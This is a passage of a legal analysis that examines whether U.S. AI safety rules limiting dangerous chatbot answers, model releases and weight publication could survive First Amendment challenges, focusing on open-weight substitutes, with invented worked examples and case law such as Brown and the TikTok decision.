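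Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI outputs are protected for two reasons. The first is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, so Barthold thinks it doesn't matter whether a language model has rights. The second reason is that companies make editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a similar claim about every stage of AI development in its criticism of Colorado's law.

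Court rulings so far give little indication of which side will win. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded at an early stage that a chatbot's words were speech, but the case later settled. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a law on AI deepfakes in elections (Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). That ruling gives AI developers little support, because a political committee that uses AI to make an advertisement is plainly expressing its own message.

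The Minnesota Attorney General's Office takes a position between these views, arguing that xAI's users have a First Amendment interest in the images but xAI does not. Barthold responds by citing *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court protected a bookseller from liability for obscene books he did not know about, because a bookseller afraid of liability would stock fewer books and the public would have fewer to read.

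A developer that argues that substitutes are easy to get weakens any claim based on its users' rights, because the rule takes little from users who can get the same answers from a downloadable model. A claim based on the developer's own editorial choices avoids this problem, since the rule restricts those choices however many substitutes exist. But a developer that already blocks weapons instructions voluntarily has a weak claim that the state has overridden its judgment, at least until it wants to relax its policy.

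### Are open-weight models like cartoons or committees?

If a court applies strict scrutiny, the developer must identify a source of comparable harm that the rule doesn't cover. Open-weight models are the obvious candidate. The developer would compare these models to the Road Runner cartoons in *Brown*, which affected children about as much as the games that California restricted. The state would compare them to the fundraising committees in *Williams-Yulee*, which asked donors for the same money that a judicial candidate would but put less pressure on them.

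The better comparison depends on the capability. For hacking, open-weight models look more like the committees, and the state could submit the test results on browser flaws, which is more evidence than Florida offered for its claim about committees. For written questions about pathogens, open-weight models look more like cartoons because they already outscore most experts. But without a recent test of closed models on the same questions, neither side could prove how large the remaining gap between open and closed models is, and under strict scrutiny the state normally loses when the evidence is unclear.

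The developer might even argue that open-weight models are more dangerous, because users can remove their safeguards, while the public version of a closed model often refuses dangerous requests. The rule would then resemble the sign code in *Reed*, which allowed other signs to be bigger and stay up longer than the church's. However, a closed model may refuse partly because the rule requires it to. The court should compare the open-weight model with the closed model as it would be without the rule, since a successful safety rule would otherwise look unnecessary.

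The answer may also depend on how the developer frames its lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office stresses that xAI brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, and must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. A facial challenge to a rule covering both hacking and biology would have to overcome the state's strong evidence on hacking. A developer would do better with an as-applied challenge, which attacks the rule only as it affects that company, because it could focus on a kind of answer that open-weight models give equally well.

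### Can a court fault a state for models it cannot reach?

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American state has little power over a company with no property or staff in the United States. The state's failure to regulate such a company is therefore poor evidence of pretext.

Even if the state has a good reason for leaving some models out, that does not make the rule effective. A model downloaded from China is just as useful to an attacker whether or not the state could have stopped its release. An AI developer challenging the rule would want to point to a less restrictive measure that works whichever model the attacker uses, which could be better screening of DNA orders or faster repair of software flaws. The challengers of the Child Online Protection Act did the same with filters.

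Salib concludes that better cyber defense would do little against bioterrorism. He thinks it is best to make models unable to produce dangerous outputs, and calls other strategies "second-best, at best". His argument is persuasive for models the law can reach, but less so when attackers have a good foreign substitute, because screening DNA orders could still stop them and a rule on American chatbots could not. The state would need evidence that the alternatives are less effective than its rule. It could start with the finding that some open-weight models can sometimes alter a DNA sequence so that screening misses it.

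The state's excuse for not covering Chinese models is also weaker than it may seem, because the state can regulate companies in the United States that host them. SB 53 does not regulate those hosts, which looks more like a legislative choice than a lack of power. The state could defend that choice by saying that hosts cannot test every model they store, but a court would want to hear that reason, and preferably see it in the legislative record.

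### Do search engines pose a different kind of risk?

An attacker using a search engine must find, check and assemble the dangerous facts, while a chatbot can do much of that work. The trial on computer-based biology problems supports this distinction, so a state does not have to treat the two alike.

The larger laboratory trial helps the state less, because it found no clear advantage for people with AI. A developer could use that result as the games industry used the testimony of California's expert. The state could fairly object that the trial was small and its models are now old, but that shows only that the evidence is uncertain, and under *Brown* the state bears the risk of uncertainty.

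A legislature could avoid most of this dispute by copying SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information into a rule on chatbot answers. The rule would then restrict only the help that search engines do not give.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt the same harmful task once. With a search engine, 1 percent succeed; with an open-weight model, 2 percent; and with a frontier model that has no safeguards, 5 percent. Without a rule, everyone uses the frontier model and 50 people succeed. If a rule makes the frontier model refuse every time, everyone switches to the open-weight model and 20 succeed, so the rule prevents 30 successes.

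The rule's benefit depends on the difference between the frontier model and the best source that people would actually use instead. A court that overlooked the open-weight model would overstate this benefit. It would assume that people fall back on the search engine, where 10 would succeed, and would credit the rule with preventing 40. A court would understate the benefit if it credited the rule with preventing none just because some substitute existed.

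That difference changes as models improve:

| | Open-weight success rate | Frontier success rate | Successes without the rule | Successes with the rule | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Open-weight model improves | 4% | 5% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Open-weight model catches up | 5% | 5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| New frontier model appears | 5% | 9% | 90 | 50 | 40 |

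When the open-weight model catches up, the rule achieves nothing, even though the frontier model is as dangerous as before. When a better frontier model appears, the rule becomes useful again. It now prevents 40 of 90 successes (44 percent), compared with 30 of 50 (60 percent) before. The number of people who succeed despite the rule has also risen, from 20 to 50. That 50 should be compared with the 90 who would have succeeded without the rule, though a developer would cite the rise from 20 as proof of failure.

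The outcome of a lawsuit could therefore depend on when the court hears it. A state might seem to have no case just after an open-weight release but might have a strong one two months later. The state would do better to present evidence that frontier models have repeatedly moved ahead of open-weight ones than to rely on one comparison. The developer would reply that the state is only predicting that this pattern will continue, and that the Court in *Brown* refused to defer to California's predictions.

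Some attackers can also wait for the open-weight model to catch up. The rule then only delays them, as Judge Warren's injunction delayed the article on the hydrogen bomb. The delay is less useful if nobody is building a defense in the meantime.

The estimate depends just as much on how many people give up and how likely they were to succeed. If 400 of the 1,000 people give up when the frontier model refuses and the other 600 switch to the original open-weight model, 12 succeed and the rule prevents 38 successes. But people who lack skill or patience are more likely to give up, and they may also have been less likely to succeed, so the state should be careful about counting every discouraged user as an attack prevented.

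The developer's voluntary safeguards could reduce the benefit much more. Suppose the company would refuse 800 of the 1,000 people even without a law. Those 800 turn to the open-weight model and 16 succeed, while the other 200 use the frontier model and 10 succeed. If a rule makes those 200 turn to the open-weight model too, the total falls from 26 to 20, so the rule prevents only six successes. The games industry's voluntary ratings weakened California's case in a similar way. The state could answer, as Justice Alito did about those ratings, that a company can abandon a voluntary policy when the pressure on it changes.

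Finally, if a small laboratory not covered by the rule offers an equally capable model without safeguards and everyone switches to it, the rule prevents nothing from its first day, even if open-weight models are far behind. This is the most direct objection to covering only *some* frontier developers. The state could cite Chief Justice Roberts's statement that it need not regulate for problems that do not exist, but only while no such laboratory exists.

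### Small cuts in catastrophic risk

Even if a state proved that its rule prevents some attacks, a challenger would cite footnote 9 of *Brown*, in which Justice Scalia dismissed marginal gains. In another invented example, the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people is 1 percent, and a rule cuts it to 0.9 percent. The reduction is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it saves an average of 10 lives a year.

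This rule probably does not fail under the footnote. Scalia was writing about progress toward a goal, and if the goal is to prevent such attacks, the rule achieves a tenth of it.

But a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny just by describing a catastrophe. If any reduction in a terrible risk were enough, however small or speculative, a legislature could restrict speech on almost any technical subject by imagining a bad enough result. The size of the harm should affect how large a reduction the state needs, but not how well it must prove that the reduction is real. *Brown*'s refusal to accept ambiguous proof would then still apply.

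That burden would be difficult to meet with an estimate of yearly risk, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a change from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Experiments can measure more directly whether a model helps people complete steps toward a weapon, and how much of that help they would still get from a substitute. A state would have a stronger case if it presented those results and explained why the steps matter. The federal government might need less evidence, because courts defer to its judgments on national security.

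### Do the gaps suggest another purpose?

The last step of the challenger's argument combines the claims that the rule prevents nothing and that the legislature was insincere in passing it, but a legislature may sincerely pass a rule that prevents nothing. Cost and convenience could fairly easily explain the gaps in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, without suspecting the legislatures of hostility to anyone's speech.

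To prove pretext, the developer would need more specific evidence, such as the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. That dispute makes the June export order more open to suspicion than either state law.

A state with no improper motive can still damage its case by changing its explanation. If it tells the public that a rule will stop biological attacks and then tells a judge that the rule merely encourages good corporate behavior, the judge may suspect that neither explanation is true.

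### Disclosure, output limits and release limits

The argument about substitutes works much better against some kinds of rules than others. The table gives the likely result for each kind if a court decides the First Amendment applies.

| | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a company's safety practices | Probably survives; substitutes hardly matter | At risk, mainly because the state compels speech |
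| Limit on dangerous answers | Probably survives while frontier models give clearly more help | Could survive with good evidence of that advantage; fails if substitutes match it |
| Limit on releasing a closed model | Could survive if safeguards would not be enough | Probably fails unless the danger is grave and well proved |
| Limit on publishing weights | Probably survives if no comparable model is public | Could survive on the same condition, with strong evidence |

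Substitutes matter little to a disclosure rule, because its purpose is to inform people about a particular company. But if the state says the reports exist to prevent attacks, the developer can ask how publishing a document stops an attacker who uses a different model. The state has a better answer if it says the aim is to warn the public and the government about risks, which is close to what California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings.

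xAI's own motion could help a state defend such reports. One of its complaints about AB 2013 was that the law does not make developers alert the public to risks or dangers, and only requires information about datasets. A law on catastrophic risk does require such warnings. They may still face strict scrutiny because they involve judgments, but that has nothing to do with substitutes.

A limit on dangerous answers is the rule most vulnerable to the argument. It works only if refusing an answer keeps some people from getting equivalent help, so the worked example applies to it directly. Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing 30 of 50 successes would almost certainly be enough. Preventing six of 26 might be enough too, since the Court in the TikTok case asked only whether the government would achieve its interest less effectively without the law. A limit that prevented none would be hard to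 defend under either intermediate or strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove the benefit for the capability in question and show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

Such a rule may also have to cover some fairly harmless answers. Salib argues that regulators should sometimes act when a model gives instructions for tear gas or rat poison, because that model may give more dangerous help once users learn to get around its safeguards. He is probably right about the technical risk, but instructions for rat poison are less harmful and easier to find elsewhere than instructions for a nerve agent. A rule that covered them would therefore be easier to challenge as both overinclusive and underinclusive. The state could reduce this problem by using such answers to test the model's safeguards, without penalizing each one.

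A limit on releasing a closed model is harder to justify, because it also keeps the model from people who want help with homework or medical research. In their 2024 Lawfare essay on SB 1047, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended even a rule that forced a developer to shelve a model until it found adequate controls. They compared it to a ban on fires during a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison also helps with underinclusiveness, since a fire ban is still useful even though lightning starts fires too. But the comparison holds only if courts treat releasing a model as conduct with an incidental effect on speech.

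Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar result by different reasoning. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if courts protected more than that, they expect that required government approval before release would survive as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards for the applicant. That is somewhat optimistic if a comparable model is already available, because procedural safeguards would not make the restriction any more effective.

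Publishing weights is different because nobody can recall them afterward. In the worked example, a limit on publishing a model with a 5 percent success rate could keep the best open-weight model's rate at 2 percent, which would also preserve the benefit of the limit on answers. The Fifth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Defense Distributed* when it let the government keep the company's unreleased gun files offline. Most of the publication limit's benefit would last only the months until another laboratory published an equally capable model.

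The argument about substitutes would be strongest against an attempt to keep AI research secret. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If foreign researchers had already published the same method, the government would find it very hard to show that one more paper would cause irreparable harm. *Progressive* is the government's best precedent for such a restraint, but the judge in that case found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature.

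## Would covering every developer cure the defect?

A legislature could close the gaps in a rule by extending it to everyone, but each extension restricts more speech, some of which may be harmless. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court (2011) said that California had "wisely" declined to restrict cartoons and pictures of guns, and in the next sentence called the state's video game law wildly underinclusive as a result. Adding cartoons would have closed one gap but made the law even harder to defend.

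Justice Scalia wrote at the end of *Brown* that a law must pursue each of its aims by means that are neither seriously underinclusive nor seriously overinclusive, so a legislature cannot cure one fault by introducing the other. He called California's Act "neither fish nor fowl" because it was too narrow to protect children and too broad to help parents.

An AI rule with only one aim could be both overinclusive and underinclusive. Suppose a state tries to prevent biological attacks by requiring approval for every new language model, but lets companies host older ones. The rule delays a student's poetry generator and leaves a dangerous older model online. Restricting the student doesn't make up for exempting the companies that host the older model.

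But extending a law to cover what it left out does not always make it overinclusive. Suppose 10 of 100 downloadable models can give real help with a pathogen. Extending a ban on pathogen instructions to those 10 restricts more speech, but only speech that contributes to the harm. Requiring approval for all 100 also burdens the 90 that cannot give such help. The word "seriously" in *Brown* and the statement in *Williams-Yulee* that tailoring need not be perfect both leave room for a few mistakes.

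### A threshold based on capabilities

A legislature could replace thresholds for revenue or computing power with tests of what a model can do. The law would then cover small models with dangerous abilities, whoever developed them, and exempt large models without such abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

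Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose using dangerous capabilities to decide whom a law covers. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would subject the company to regulation. Testing each model separately could miss dangerous combinations, such as a capable agent with little information about pathogens paired with a weaker model that has a lot.

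A capability threshold might also make it harder for the state to avoid strict scrutiny. Counting arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, but a pathogen test grades the model's answers. Mark and Scher think a court could well find that mandatory safety tests based on text restrict content. A legislature that fits its rule more closely to the harm could therefore have to meet a legal standard that requires a closer fit. This objection may apply less to hacking tests, because they can measure whether a model takes control of a computer instead of the information it gives a person.

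The threshold would also have to be specific. In *Brown*, Justice Alito objected to undefined words such as "deviant", and a statute covering models with "dangerous capabilities" would be open to the same objection. Naming a test and a passing score would help, but the choice of score could greatly change which models the law covers. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's study beat the median expert on the pathogen test, so a threshold at that level would cover them all, whether or not they could help someone make a pathogen.

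A two-step rule would probably work better. Developers above a threshold of computing power or spending would have to run the tests, and the results would determine who had the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. A company above that threshold would have to test its models even if it preferred not to look for dangers. The government could test popular models from smaller developers itself, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. The rule would still miss some small developers, but the legislature could explain why.

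### Safety compliance as a condition of market access

MacCarthy's proposal would close more of the gaps. The federal government would require all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with its safety rules as a condition of access to the American market, and it would ban models that failed their assessments. The rules would cover the Chinese open-weight models that federal testing reportedly leaves out, and the government would also enforce them against companies that host copies.

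The usual objection is that such a ban would not work. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, who says people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that people generally download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

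MacCarthy is right that a ban can be useful even if some people evade it. Banning a model would deter casual users and most businesses. But a determined attacker is more likely to find a copy, and nobody can recall the copies that people downloaded before the ban. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore computers and customers. He proposes cooperating with China, and thinks that controlling access to the American market would give the United States leverage in those talks. Until the talks succeeded, the rule would still have a large gap abroad.

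The TikTok decision gives this proposal some support. The U.S. Supreme Court counted it in the law's favor that the ban was conditional and would end once the app was free of Chinese control. MacCarthy's ban would also be conditional, since a developer could fix its model and return to the market. However, his condition looks content-based, because a developer whose chatbot failed for explaining how to make a virus would comply by changing the chatbot's answers. TikTok could not comply by changing what it published.

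### Restrictions on publishing weights

Requiring approval before publishing weights would raise another problem. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, argued that courts would probably treat such a license as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional (CDT 2024). It thought a licensing scheme would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, time limits and prompt access to a court. Mark and Scher are more confident that a scheme with safeguards would survive, and would add that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

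Mark and Scher also disagree with CDT about whether weights are speech at all. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine reads. Engineers discuss training algorithms with each other, they argue, but nobody uses trillions of parameters to express an idea to another person. CDT concedes that people cannot read weights directly, and that earlier courts thought it important that programmers could read source code. But it argues, much as Paradis does, that weights reflect a vast amount of human language, which may make them more expressive than encryption software.

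Existing cases do not settle this disagreement. Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein*, a dispute over encryption software. They read the Ninth Circuit's opinion as declining to protect object code, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. CDT takes the opposite view, that object code can be expressive, and cites the 2001 appeal in the New York DVD case, though the publisher still lost.

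The availability of substitutes might matter even under intermediate scrutiny. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption software, a federal appeals court said the government must show that its regulation will relieve real harms "in a direct and material way". A ban on publishing one set of weights might not do that if an equally capable set were already online.

CDT suggests ways to reduce the constitutional risk, but two of them would weaken a rule on weights. It thinks regulating after publication is constitutionally safer than requiring a license beforehand, but a later penalty cannot retrieve the weights. It also thinks the government has more freedom to restrict commercial publishers than noncommercial ones, but a rule limited to companies would let a university or hobbyist publish a model with the same dangerous abilities.

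### Foreign developers and American recipients

Foreign laboratories would find it harder than American ones to challenge a market-access rule. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), it allowed the government to impose the same condition on those groups' foreign affiliates, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The affiliates were legally separate, so the American groups' rights did not extend to them.

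A company in Beijing therefore probably could not bring a free speech claim over a model it published from China, though its American subsidiary could bring one over the subsidiary's own speech. Just Security's *Immigration Maximalism at the Supreme Court* objects that the precedents cited in the 2020 opinion do not support the rule that the opinion called "long settled". That criticism is unlikely to help a foreign developer, because the Court has since applied the rule in the TikTok case to any speech by ByteDance abroad. A developer could still point out that the 2020 case was about conditions on government money, not a ban on publication.

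Americans who want to use a foreign model have a stronger claim, because the Constitution also gives them some right to receive speech from abroad. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court first recognized such a right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about communist propaganda in the mail. Under the procedure challenged in that case, the post office assumed that anyone who did not return its postcard within 20 days did not want that publication or any similar one. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that a marketplace of ideas with sellers but no buyers would be "barren".

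A ban on downloading a model would burden Americans much more than the postcard requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Lamont*. But the Court decided that case on the narrow ground that people had to request their mail in writing, and it did not consider customs officers' right to inspect foreign material for contraband. The government would argue that a model capable of helping with a weapon is more like contraband than propaganda. An American user would answer that the same model also translates letters and explains chemistry homework. That is a good argument against banning the whole model, but a much weaker one against a rule that blocks only weapons instructions.

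The legislature therefore cannot cite Chinese laboratories' free speech rights to justify leaving them out. It could cite the burden on American users, but a rule on American models would burden those users as well.

### An exclusion for public information

The legislature could instead exclude answers that add nothing to public information, an idea borrowed from SB 53. This would largely close the gap for search engines. It would also make the rule less overinclusive, since chatbots could still explain textbook biology.

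It is hard to decide what an answer adds to information that is already public. A developer that had to make this comparison for every answer might refuse many harmless requests to be safe. Alito raised this concern in *Brown*, quoting an older decision that vague laws make speakers "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The legislature would also have to decide whether assembling scattered public facts adds anything. An exclusion that ignored the help this gives users would permit some of the most dangerous answers.

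Testing kinds of tasks would be more practical than testing individual answers. A regulator could measure how well people perform a task with ordinary public sources and how much better they do with a model. The rule would then apply only to tasks where the model gave a clear advantage. Developers could train their models to refuse to help with those tasks and would not have to check the scientific literature before every reply.

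The exclusion should probably count downloadable models as public sources, although SB 53 does not. Otherwise the rule would restrict answers that anyone could get from a download. Closed models under the same rule should still not count, or developers could excuse their own models' answers by pointing to a competitor's. The rule would cover less as open-weight models improved. A developer might speed this up by publishing one of its older models, unless the law also limited publication.

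### A record of reasons and regular review

A legislature could also keep the gap and explain it in the legislative record, which California failed to do in *Brown*. A good record helped Congress in the TikTok case. TikTok argued that Congress would not have passed the law if it hadn't been concerned about Chinese control of what users saw. The justices disagreed, partly because the House report focused overwhelmingly on data collection and described five years of government efforts to deal with it. They also noted that no legislator seemed to have disputed the danger to users' data.

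The most useful evidence for an AI rule would be a comparison of the covered models with the best substitutes on the same tasks. The legislature should also record why it left out particular developers or hosts and which less restrictive measures it considered. In the TikTok case, the Court contrasted Congress with a state that had ignored such measures even though they had worked elsewhere. A legislature restricting answers about pathogens should therefore explain why better screening of DNA orders would not be enough.

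Some of the best evidence may be too dangerous to publish, and a court might not consider it in secret. In the TikTok case, the justices relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that they should not consider evidence the government had hidden from the other side. This could be a serious problem for the federal government, whose process for measuring models' cyber abilities is classified. The government might have to publish its methods and overall scores while withholding the dangerous answers.

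Even a good record can go out of date quickly. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed models, a yearly review could come months after they have caught up. CDT recommended that the government monitor open models so that it would know when one added a material risk. The same monitoring could show when a restriction on closed models had stopped being useful.

The law would also need a way to respond once the change was noticed. Mark and Scher warn that agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI, so the legislature could decide in advance what should happen. For example, a statute could suspend a limit on a certain kind of answer when a downloadable model matches the covered models on a named test, and restore the limit when a new frontier model moves clearly ahead. The list of covered companies would need revising less often because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan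 point out, the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But developers would have to keep adjusting their safeguards, and those that relaxed them during a suspension might be unable to restore them quickly.
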